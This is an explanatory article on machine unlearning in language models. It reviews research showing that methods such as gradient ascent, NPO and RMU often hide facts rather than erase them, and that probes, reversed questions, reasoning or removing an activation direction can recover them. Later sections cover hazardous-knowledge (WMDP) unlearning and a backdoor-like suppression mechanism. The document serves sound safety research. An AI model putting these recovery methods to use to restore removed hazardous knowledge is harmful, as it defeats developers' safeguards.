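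The difference between A and B persists in nonlinear networks. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer networks to detect "clauses", such as whether four particular inputs are all switched on. These networks are simple enough that a researcher can see from the weights which neurons (the units of a layer) detect which clause. Kodama and colleagues then tried to remove one clause with gradient ascent, an unlearning method that reverses training to increase the error on unwanted data. They chose settings at which a network stopped detecting the clause altogether.

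Gradient ascent had barely changed the weights that encoded the clause. On a scale where 0 means the same pattern of weights and 1 means an unrelated pattern, the distance from the original was 0.000 in the neurons that detect clauses and 0.002 in those that prevent false alarms. The researchers also trained new networks to imitate the original using only data about the other clauses, and their distance from it was about 1. That distance alone doesn't prove that the clause was absent, since a new network could encode it in different neurons. But further training on the other clauses restored the missing one in 46% of the gradient-ascent networks and in none of the imitators. The gradient-ascent networks were therefore closer to System A than to System B.

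### Looking for the right layer

A language model has dozens of layers, so anyone who wants to remove a fact has to decide which of them to change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed an influential method for investigating this. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then ran the same prompt with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which made the right answer much less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the activations at one point in the network to their original values, then measured how much of the lost probability returned.

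They called this procedure causal tracing. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored components separately, feed-forward layers at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

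Meng and colleagues then treated the second matrix of one middle feed-forward layer as an associative memory like W. They derived a formula that makes a chosen key k\* return a new value while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C summarises how the other keys are distributed, and Λ is proportional to the gap between the new value and the matrix's current output. They named the method ROME, for rank-one model editing, and tested it on 7,500 false statements. After each edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the right answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. The edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's output for the Space Needle's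 location does not change its output for Seattle's iconic landmark.

In the two-fact memory, the same formula can make Alice's key return (−0.6, 1.2), as in System C, while Bob's key still returns (0.8, 2.6). Bob's answer therefore still contains 0.6 times Alice's value. An edit that leaves every other answer unchanged also leaves in place whatever the unwanted fact contributed to those answers. This isn't a flaw in ROME, which was built to study how models store facts rather than to erase them.

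*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing barely predicted where edits would succeed, although ROME's success a year earlier had seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are. The study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and then edited each fact at several different layers. Many facts traced to layers well outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit, yet ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. The correlation between the strength of the trace at a layer and the success of edits there was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's default layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

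ROME worked almost everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to explain, but Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried to erase facts by lowering the probability of the true answer, reasoning that location might matter more for removal. Across all the variants and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

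Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the stored fact has changed, because the edit may have left the original in place and outweighed it from another layer. The researchers still consider causal tracing useful for showing where activations carry a fact while the model answers, but they treat where to intervene to change the answer as a separate question.

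These early studies used short English prompts and models that are small by current standards, but researchers still rely on the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites the result as a reason to doubt that the computationally demanding tracing step is worthwhile. It also notes evidence that attention layers hold a substantial share of factual knowledge, although most editing methods change only feed-forward layers.

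### Several routes to one fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) offers an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. The researchers looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to recall a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel's name and gave the others activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need Merkel's activations in those other layers.

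Hochman and colleagues tested 2,000 prompts on each of two models with about eight billion weights. Recalling a fact typically took several steps, on average about six in Llama 3.1 and eight in Qwen3, including the initial conversion of the name into numbers. The necessary layers were often not adjacent. They propose that an edit succeeds when it interrupts one of these necessary steps, whether or not the fact is stored there.

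They also found a second set of layers that could produce the same answer for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative routes were longer and ran through deeper layers. There may be more of them, because the search did not try every combination. The experiment forced the models to use these routes, so it doesn't establish that a model uses them in normal operation. They may be leftovers from training. Even an unused route matters for erasure, because someone with access to the weights could use it after a developer had blocked the main one.

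The format of a question can also determine which weights matter. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 230 facts at 105 saved stages of one model's training, using six formats that included open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. If a model kept one copy of each fact, a fact it could use in one format should also be available in any other format it had already mastered. In 47.9% of the cases that could test this, the fact did not appear in the other format when it should have.

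Elhelo and colleagues searched trained models for small groups of neurons and attention components that supported one fact in one format. For facts about countries' official languages in a seven-billion-weight model, switching off such a group cut accuracy in the target format by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. Because the search favored groups this specific, the result shows that they exist, but not that a model stores all its knowledge this way. It still suggests that a developer who stops a model from giving a fact in answer to open questions may leave that fact available in multiple choice. Step-by-step reasoning could also bring it back. In a test on landmarks and their countries, switching off the groups cut another model's accuracy by 20–72% when it answered directly, but by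 only 12–30% when it reasoned first.

Other evidence points to more compact storage. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a neuron for Barack Obama that also responded to most misspellings of his name. When they reversed and amplified its signal, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 well-known people and places they tried, 131 had a neuron with a similarly selective effect. Signals in the other models they tested were weaker and less consistent.

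Such a neuron is the closest thing to an index entry that anyone has found in a model's weights, although the file doesn't list these neurons and Yona and colleagues, who call them access points, had to find each one by experiment. In another test, they replaced each name in a set of questions with "X" and activated the matching neuron. The right answer was then among the model's five most likely continuations 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for someone else. A single early neuron can therefore give access to facts that many later weights help to supply, which is consistent with the multi-layer routes that Hochman and colleagues found. Silencing the Obama neuron changed no weights, so all the information about him was still stored in the model. A developer who permanently disabled such a neuron would probably remove a means of access to the facts without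 erasing them.

### If the location were known

To check whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, researchers need to know which weights store the fact. They could use an attribution method, which scores weights by how much they contribute to an answer, but then they would be checking one uncertain method against another. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing, before training, which weights would store the fact.

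Researchers continued the training of two open models, with one billion and seven billion weights, on text that included the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and allowed each group's text to change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could change all the eligible weights. The task was then to make a model forget people from three groups and remember people from the other three, whose details were in different weights. A classifier used to detect traces of this restricted training in the weights scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. Even though the researchers had confined the facts to particular weights, the classifier could barely distinguish those weights from the rest.

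Boglioni and colleagues found that leading unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' answers. But they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks often recovered the details the methods were meant to remove. When the researchers gave a simple method the location of those details in the weights, it removed them thoroughly and held up well against the same attacks.

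This is good evidence that not knowing where a fact is stored is a large part of the problem. The experiment probably understates the remaining difficulty, because it stored the details to be forgotten and the details to be kept in separate weights. Ordinary training doesn't separate them, so Alice's address and Bob's can contribute to the same weight, as they do to the 2.4 in W. A developer who knew exactly which weights to change would still have to work out how much of each one to remove.

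## Why can a system fail to produce information it still holds?

AI systems often fail to produce information that nobody has tried to delete. If a developer asks a model for Alice's address after unlearning and gets no answer, the unlearning may have worked, or the model may still hold the address and have failed to retrieve it. The more common such failures are, the weaker the evidence a missing answer gives that the address was erased.

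### Missed memories in vector search

Suppose an assistant has saved the sentence "The user lives at 14 Elm Street", and the user asks which pharmacy is closest to her. The embedding of her question may be closer to saved memories about her prescriptions than to her address, because the address sentence mentions neither pharmacies nor distance. If the assistant adds only the three closest memories to the model's input and the address ranks fourth, the model never receives it. Some systems also require a minimum similarity, which can exclude even the closest memory.

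Filters can also exclude a stored item. If the assistant saved an address during a chat about work and now searches only personal chats, the address will not appear however well it matches the query. A system that filters only after finding the ten closest items may return nothing, even if the eleventh item would have passed.

A graph index such as HNSW can miss an item that meets every condition because it compares the query with only some of the stored vectors. Engineers measure this with recall, the share of the closest items that a search returns. At a recall of 0.95 for the ten nearest items, a search misses one of them every two searches on average. A vector that few others link to is hard to reach from almost anywhere in the graph, so an index with high average recall can still miss the same memory repeatedly. Rewording the question may not bring that memory back, as it usually would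 if misses were independent.

Engineers with access to the store can tell these failures apart by comparing the question with every stored vector, which is slow but skips nothing. If the address now appears, the approximate search had missed it. If it appears only when they remove the filter, the filter had excluded it. Otherwise, its rank and similarity score show how far the question was from the stored sentence and which cut-off excluded it. Engineers can also read the stored text to check whether the address is there, but nobody can read a model's weights in this way.

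### No route from the question

A model can memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in that order. They trained small language models on these texts until the models predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

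With one biography per person, a model answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half correctly. Many of those correct answers were birth dates, which came straight after the name and which the model got right 33% of the time. Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

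To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. In the model that had seen one biography per person, a probe did little better than chance at identifying the employer until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the text before it in the biography. In the model trained on varied biographies, a probe could read all six details almost perfectly soon after the person's name. The first model therefore cannot produce the employer when a question gives only a name, but it can when given the opening sentences of the biography. Someone who tested it with such questions would wrongly conclude that it did not hold the information.

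Training a model on questions can also help it retrieve stored details, even without varied text. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with a single biography each. Giving some people varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one. A model's ability to retrieve Alice's details may therefore depend partly on what its training data included about other people.

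A model can also fail to produce a fact when a question reverses the order in which the training text stated it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that all kept the same order. When the description came first in both the training text and the question, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time. When the training text put the name first, the model gave the right description from the name in half of the cases, but it never produced the name from the description. The right name was no more probable than a random one. An investigator who tried only that direction would have found no sign of the fact, even with access to the model's probabilities.

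Berglund and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

Newer models have a milder form of the problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, usually about 100 words. They counted it as known only if the model reliably answered four questions about it, two in the order of the text and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without time to reason they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when the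 order was reversed. On multiple-choice questions, the reversed order was no harder for any of the 13 models, so they could recognise answers they could not produce.

The passage may have helped the models guess, although the researchers selected facts that seemed hard to guess. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Failure to recall a fact is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks it when the fact is obscure, and most people who want their details deleted are obscure. Even a little-read Wikipedia page is more prominent than a private address, so the exact figures may not apply to personal details.

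If a model still holds a fact but can't retrieve it from one cue, a different cue can reveal it. Cues worth trying include the opening of the original text, the reverse question, and a list of possible answers.

### A competing answer

Training on new material can quickly hide old facts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

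The researchers took copies of the model from different stages of this training. They retrained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps answered almost all the test questions correctly, and even the final copy answered 96% correctly. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so those answers must have remained in the weights. The retraining was brief, but it required questions about tens of thousands of people.

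Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a more exact mechanism. Their model learned about two groups of invented people, with each group's hometowns, employers and other details drawn from its own list. It then trained on new people whose details all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group's details collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and then declined slowly and permanently.

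The cause is similar to the interference between Alice and Bob in the two-fact memory. All questions about hometowns have similar keys, so training on a new person also shifts the model's answers about everyone else. Because the new answers come from one list, these shifts raise the scores of the same cities and add up. Suppose a model scores Alice's possible hometowns at 5 for Boston, 3 for Chicago, 2 for Lyon and 1 for Turin, and answers with the highest-scoring city. Training on people from Lyon and Turin then adds 4 to each of those two scores. Lyon now wins with 6, but Boston still leads Chicago by 2, so what the model learned about Alice has survived. Subtracting the shared shift of 4 from Lyon and Turin makes Boston the answer again.

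Palit and colleagues did much the same with their trained model. When they subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained. That decline came from changes specific to individual facts, which amount to real forgetting. They tested only one language model trained on ordinary text, the small OLMo 2 1B. Removing a single direction from each of its weight updates largely reversed the collapse, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

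*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split between fast suppression and slow loss in networks that had learned the rules of a grammar. Fine-tuning suppressed the rules, but for a time afterward the networks relearned most of them much faster than an untrained network could learn them. This advantage disappeared once the slower loss set in.

A competing answer is likely blocking the right one if the right one still ranks above other alternatives of its own kind and the system produces it once the competitor loses its advantage. In the example, an investigator who offered only Boston and Chicago as choices would get the right answer.

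### A learned refusal

Developers train assistants to decline some questions, including questions about private people. This training can make a refusal more likely than the answer while leaving the information in place. It can also be easy to undo. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a chat version of Llama 2 resisted every request in a test of harmful instructions. After further training on ten examples, it resisted none. After training on ten examples of refusals, it again resisted about 99% of the requests. So little training is unlikely to have added and then removed much knowledge.

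Some models refuse a question by saying "I don't know" rather than "I can't share that", which makes the refusal harder to recognize. Comparing the model with a version from before its refusal training can expose these cases. Berglund and colleagues made a similar comparison because they suspected that GPT-4's privacy training might have made it avoid questions about celebrities' families. They tested Llama 1 models without such training and found the same imbalance between naming parents and naming children. Refusals may have lowered GPT-4's score, but they could not explain the whole pattern.

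### A decoding rule that passes over a likely answer

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule turns those probabilities into text. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Suppose that for the first word of Alice's street, a model gives "Oak" a probability of 0.55 and "Elm" 0.45. After "Oak", it gives "Lane" 0.5 and splits the rest between "Road" and "Avenue". After "Elm", it gives "Street" 0.9. Greedy decoding produces "Oak Lane", which has an overall probability of 0.275, even though "Elm Street" is more probable at 0.405.

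Other decoding rules pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so asking again can produce a different answer. Even so, an answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 attempts.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's knowledge such decoding rules keep out of its answers. They asked three open models, each with seven to nine billion weights, about 1,700 questions on subjects such as spouses and authors. Greedy decoding gave the right answer 21.2% of the time on average. Sampling 1,000 answers and choosing the one with the highest overall probability raised this only to 22.3%, so the greedy rule itself had suppressed few correct answers.

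The researchers then trained a probe on other questions to predict from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. In 9% of the test questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A decoding rule that relies on the model's probabilities is unlikely to find such answers. In one example, the main obstacle was a competing answer. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, a model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It gave "Volvo Buses" almost none, although the probe ranked that answer first.

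Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They tested a model with 0.6 billion weights on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" was still usually higher for valid conclusions. When one valid and one invalid conclusion were compared, this relative probability was higher for the valid one about 89% of the time, while an internal probe picked the valid one 96% of the time. Setting a stricter threshold for "yes", chosen on other logical structures, raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

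Here the decoding rule clearly hid information that was visible in the probabilities. This doesn't explain the result from Gekhman and colleagues, who compared how candidate answers to the same question rank, because moving one threshold cannot change that order. Villuri and colleagues also found that in a task where models wrote out conclusions, visible features such as an answer's length predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. This matters less for short names, but some of the answers that the probe ranked first may have been merely plausible. Both studies used small models.

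### Is a fact that no question can reach still knowledge?

One could object that a model does not know a fact if no query can extract it, just as a student who can never use a fact hardly knows it. The investigator may also supply the information that seems to be recovered. For example, a suitable code can turn any list of random numbers into Alice's address, but the address is then in the code rather than in the numbers.

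The better experiments make it unlikely that the investigator supplied the recovered fact. Zheng and colleagues tested the model on facts about people who were absent from the retraining data, and Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions separate from the ones used to test it.

In practice, "no query" also tends to mean no query that anyone has tried yet, and reasoning or further training can make a fact retrievable. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, letting reasoning models think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning let models answer simple questions that they effectively could not answer otherwise. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language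 Models* (2026) reports that models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, can teach them to do it better. An assistant that cannot give Alice's address today might therefore give it after an update that contains nothing about her.

The objection is sound if it specifies a reader and the methods that reader can use, since information is always erased relative to a reader. But the claim that the reader can't recover the address with any of those methods is much stronger than the claim that the model failed to answer some questions.

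A correct answer that appears after a change of prompt doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact either. Models had apparently never encoded some of the facts they got right only by reasoning, so they may have inferred or guessed those answers. A model could infer Alice's country from her name and language, but a correct house number would be much harder to explain that way.

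## Do unlearning methods remove knowledge or block its expression?

Unlearning is a kind of training, and developers usually judge it by the model's answers afterwards. It could therefore appear to succeed by keeping a fact out of the answers while leaving it in the weights, as often happens in accidental forgetting. Researchers have examined the activations and neurons of models after unlearning and found that most still held much of the knowledge. But some results suggest real loss, and a trace inside a model isn't always knowledge that anyone could use.

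### Invented authors and hazardous questions

Much of this research relies on two sets of questions. TOFU, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget usually 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the model's earlier training data contained nothing about these authors, researchers can produce a true reference model by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the other authors. The drawback is that the model learns these facts in a short period at the end of its training, whereas it learns most facts from many pages over a much longer period.

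Hazardous knowledge has no such reference, because it is scattered through the original training data and retraining a large model without it is very expensive. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides a substitute measure, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Publishing questions about how to build weapons would itself be dangerous, so the experts who wrote WMDP asked about related knowledge, such as precursors or components of the hazardous kind. A successful unlearning method should bring a model's score down to about 25% without lowering its scores on general tests.

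Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help a malicious user. They don't claim that a model with a high score could help one, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that has had only ordinary training, but it is weaker after unlearning, because the model may have lost only the ability to answer this kind of question.

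### What each method rewards

An unlearning method defines a loss, a number that training is designed to minimize. In the formulas below, P(y|x) is the probability the model currently gives to answer y after question x. F is the forget set, R is the retain set, and "mean" is the average over one of these sets.

Gradient ascent has the simplest loss:

L = mean_F[log P(y|x)]

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so training can always lower the loss further, however unlikely the unwanted answers become. A model computes a raw score for each possible token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For a one-token answer with probability p, the loss pushes down on that token's logit with a strength of 1 − p. This strength rises from 0.05 when p is 0.95 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on answers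 the model has almost stopped giving, and the side effects can be severe. When Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used it to make a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights forget facts about celebrities, accuracy on the facts the model was supposed to keep fell from 89% to 58%.

Gradient difference adds a second term to protect those facts:

L = mean_F[log P(y|x)] − λ · mean_R[log P(y|x)]

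The minus sign means training now raises the probability of answers in the retain set, and λ sets how much this counts. In the same test, the model kept 81% accuracy on the retain set. But the first term still has no lower limit.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, gives it one:

L = (2/β) · mean_F[log(1 + (P(y|x)/P₀(y|x))^β)]

P₀ is the probability that the model gave to the same answer before unlearning, and β is a positive number that controls how soon the gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio P/P₀. At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1, so the two methods do the same thing. With β = 0.1, the multiplier falls to 0.77 when the answer has become 100 times less likely and to 0.18 when it has become ten billion times less likely. A 20-token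 answer becomes ten billion times less likely if each token becomes only about three times less likely. Yang and colleagues found the largest benefit in Qwen 2.5, where accuracy on the retain set fell from 75% to 73% with NPO but to 36% with gradient ascent.

All three methods reward a model for giving low probabilities to certain answers, and their formulas contain nothing about the weights that produced those answers. Li and colleagues' own method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), targets activations instead:

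L = mean_F[‖h(x) − c·u‖²] + α · mean_R[‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

Here x is a piece of text, h(x) is the list of activations it produces at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the list from that layer before unlearning. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which researchers choose before training and then keep fixed. The number c scales u up, α sets the weight of the second term, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two lists. The first term pulls the activations for hazardous text towards one meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

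RMU's formula has no term for the model's answers. If its first term reached zero, every hazardous text would produce identical activations at the chosen layer, and the later layers could not distinguish one question from another. The later layers would still keep any facts stored in their weights, because RMU usually changes only the chosen layer and a few before it. In practice the first term stays above zero, so some of the difference between questions still reaches the later layers.

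None of these losses distinguishes a model that no longer stores a fact from one that stores it but has been trained not to output it. Training also changes the existing weights in small steps and stops once the loss or the test score is low enough, so it tends to end close to the original model. Suppressing a fact often takes a smaller change than removing it.

### Lowering one score at the end

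Suppose a model is choosing among four names for Alice's street, and its logits are 5 for "Elm" and 1 each for "Oak", "Ash" and "Pine". To get probabilities, it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. "Elm" gets 148.4 out of 156.6, or 95%. If unlearning subtracts 5 from the logit for "Elm" just before this last calculation, "Elm" gets 1 out of 9.2, or 11%, and each of the others gets about 30%.

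The model will now usually name the wrong street, but its computations before the subtraction are unchanged, so anyone who can read the earlier activations can still find the answer. An investigator might also notice the subtraction from the outputs, because "Elm" always comes last, at 11%, well below the 25% expected from a model that had never learned where Alice lived. Subtracting 4 instead would hide the change better, because all four logits would be 1 and each street would have a probability of 25%.

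A fixed penalty on the word "Elm" would also stop the model from writing about elm trees. Unlearning therefore needs a component that lowers the word's score only when the question is about Alice. Yang and colleagues looked for such components, which they call "spurious unlearning neurons". For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the rate at which the right answer's probability changes with that activation. A neuron with a positive product supports the answer, and one with a negative product works against it.

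Suppose two neurons contribute 3 and 2 to the score for "Elm". An unlearning method can bring the total to zero by shrinking both contributions to zero, or by leaving them alone and making another neuron contribute −5. Yang and colleagues compared five methods, including the four above, and found that negative contributions to the right answer's score grew in size by more than the positive ones shrank. They then built a method that penalises any growth in the negative contributions. With this method, positive contributions to the unwanted answers fell across all layers, and the forgetting held up better under later training.

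Their measure is rough, because a neuron's effect on a probability depends on how high the probability already is. In the street example, a small rise in the logit for "Elm" changes its probability in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.049 before the subtraction and 0.097 after it. A neuron that supports "Elm" would therefore appear twice as influential even if it had not changed. The better evidence for their account is that forgetting became more durable when they prevented the growth in opposition.

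### Reading the answer from earlier layers

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) generalize the street example to a direction v in a model's last layer of activations, meaning a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers. If moving along v adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities stay the same, since logits of 6, 6, 6 and 6 give the same result as 1, 1, 1 and 1. Information that the model holds along v is then invisible in its output. The number ε measures how far v falls short of this ideal. It is the largest change that a step of length 1 along v makes to any logit, after subtracting a common amount chosen to make ε as small as possible.

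Let S be the sensitive answer, which varies from question to question. Each possible answer has an average position μ along v, and the activations scatter around it with variance τ². Reisizadeh and colleagues derive two bounds:

information about S in the activations ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

information about S in the chosen token ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

Var(μ) is the variance of the average positions, and N, their "entropy power", is another measure of how widely they are spread. The two are equal for positions that follow a bell curve. Suppose both are 3, the scatter has variance 1 and ε is 0.01. The activations then carry at least ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question, while the output carries at most 0.0003 nats, or about 0.0004 bits. Because ε depends on the model's final step and N depends on the layers before it, a developer can drive the bound on the output to zero without changing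 the bound on the activations.

The theorem treats the scatter as independent of the input text, which can't be strictly true of a real model because a network computes the same activations every time it processes the same text. The theorem also shows only that information could be hidden in a model this way. To find out whether this happens in unlearned models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes that produce answers in words. Each probe takes the activations at one layer as input. They initialised it as a copy of the model's own final step, trained it on part of the forget set and tested it on questions from the rest.

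One question in MUSE, a test of forgetting news articles and books, was about the year of a party. The correct answer was 2005. A seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO and 2000 after unlearning with a simplified form of NPO. In both cases, a probe three layers before the end produced 2005. The researchers report substantial recoverable information at several layers across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, including in models that had passed the usual tests.

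Reisizadeh and colleagues' results also weaken a claim about RMU. Li and colleagues had reported that linear probes, which compute only weighted sums of a model's activations, could not recover the knowledge RMU targeted, but they scored those probes on multiple-choice questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that a model can fail every such question if training disturbs the ranking of a few tokens at a single position. Using probes that have to produce the answer in words, they found severe leakage from RMU models. RMU had apparently kept the simpler probes from recovering the information without removing it.

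### Choosing a letter and ranking the answers

In the usual multiple-choice test, a model reads a question with four answers labelled A to D, and the grader checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. The score depends on both the model's knowledge of the fact and its ability to match that fact to the right letter, so unlearning can lower the score by damaging either one. A grader can avoid the letters by ranking the answers by the probability the model assigns to the full text of each one, given the question.

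The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model gives the text of the right answer a probability of one in a million and the text of each wrong answer one in ten million. The right answer ranks first by a factor of ten, even if the same model picks the wrong letter. But the model would almost never write that answer unprompted, so the ranking shows that the model can distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, but not that it would give the right answer.

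In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied the ranking test to publicly available models that had already gone through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Shone did the work as a fellow at Anthropic. They conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The test covered 23 models and 1,987 questions, according to Infobae's press report on the work, *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). The models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer letter had dropped towards chance, but in 14 of the 23, the text of the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

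With four candidates, chance would put the right answer first only a quarter of the time. A model that had never read about cybersecurity might score somewhat above 25%, because wrong answers in multiple-choice tests are sometimes less plausible than the right one even to a reader who doesn't know the subject. Such questions are probably more common among those the original model got right. But a model without knowledge of cybersecurity would have to score far above 25% to explain why the right answer came first on most questions.

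Shone and Dunlap also looked for the neurons responsible and found that the methods hide answers in two ways. One is seen after gradient ascent, NPO, its simplified form or a method called TAR, when the models seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end, much as in the street example. A second press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), adds that these methods strengthened neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, by three to 50 times, and by hundreds of times under TAR. The damage therefore extended to text unrelated to cybersecurity.

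The methods with the best scores on the standard test worked differently. Shone and Dunlap compare them to a backdoor, which in security means hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Here the trigger is the topic. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text. A neuron's contribution to later layers grows in proportion to its activity, so an increase this large can overwhelm the other signals.

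A two-number example shows why this disrupts an answer without destroying it. Suppose the activations after a question are (2, 1), and the 2 carries the answer. Later layers rescale their input to length 1, so the 2 reaches them as 0.89. If a neuron adds 100 to the second number, the activations become (2, 101), and the 2 reaches them as 0.02. The layers that depend on it will probably produce nonsense, but subtracting 100 from the second number restores (2, 1) exactly.

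Two researchers had found something similar in 2024, in an informal analysis of Zephyr-7B, one of the models that Li and colleagues had applied RMU to. When the model read hazardous questions, its activations changed abruptly at the layer RMU had targeted, and it replied with gibberish. The researchers estimated the direction of this change and removed it. The model then answered in coherent sentences and recovered about 71% of the score it had lost on biology questions and 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity.

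### Whether the repair supplies the answer

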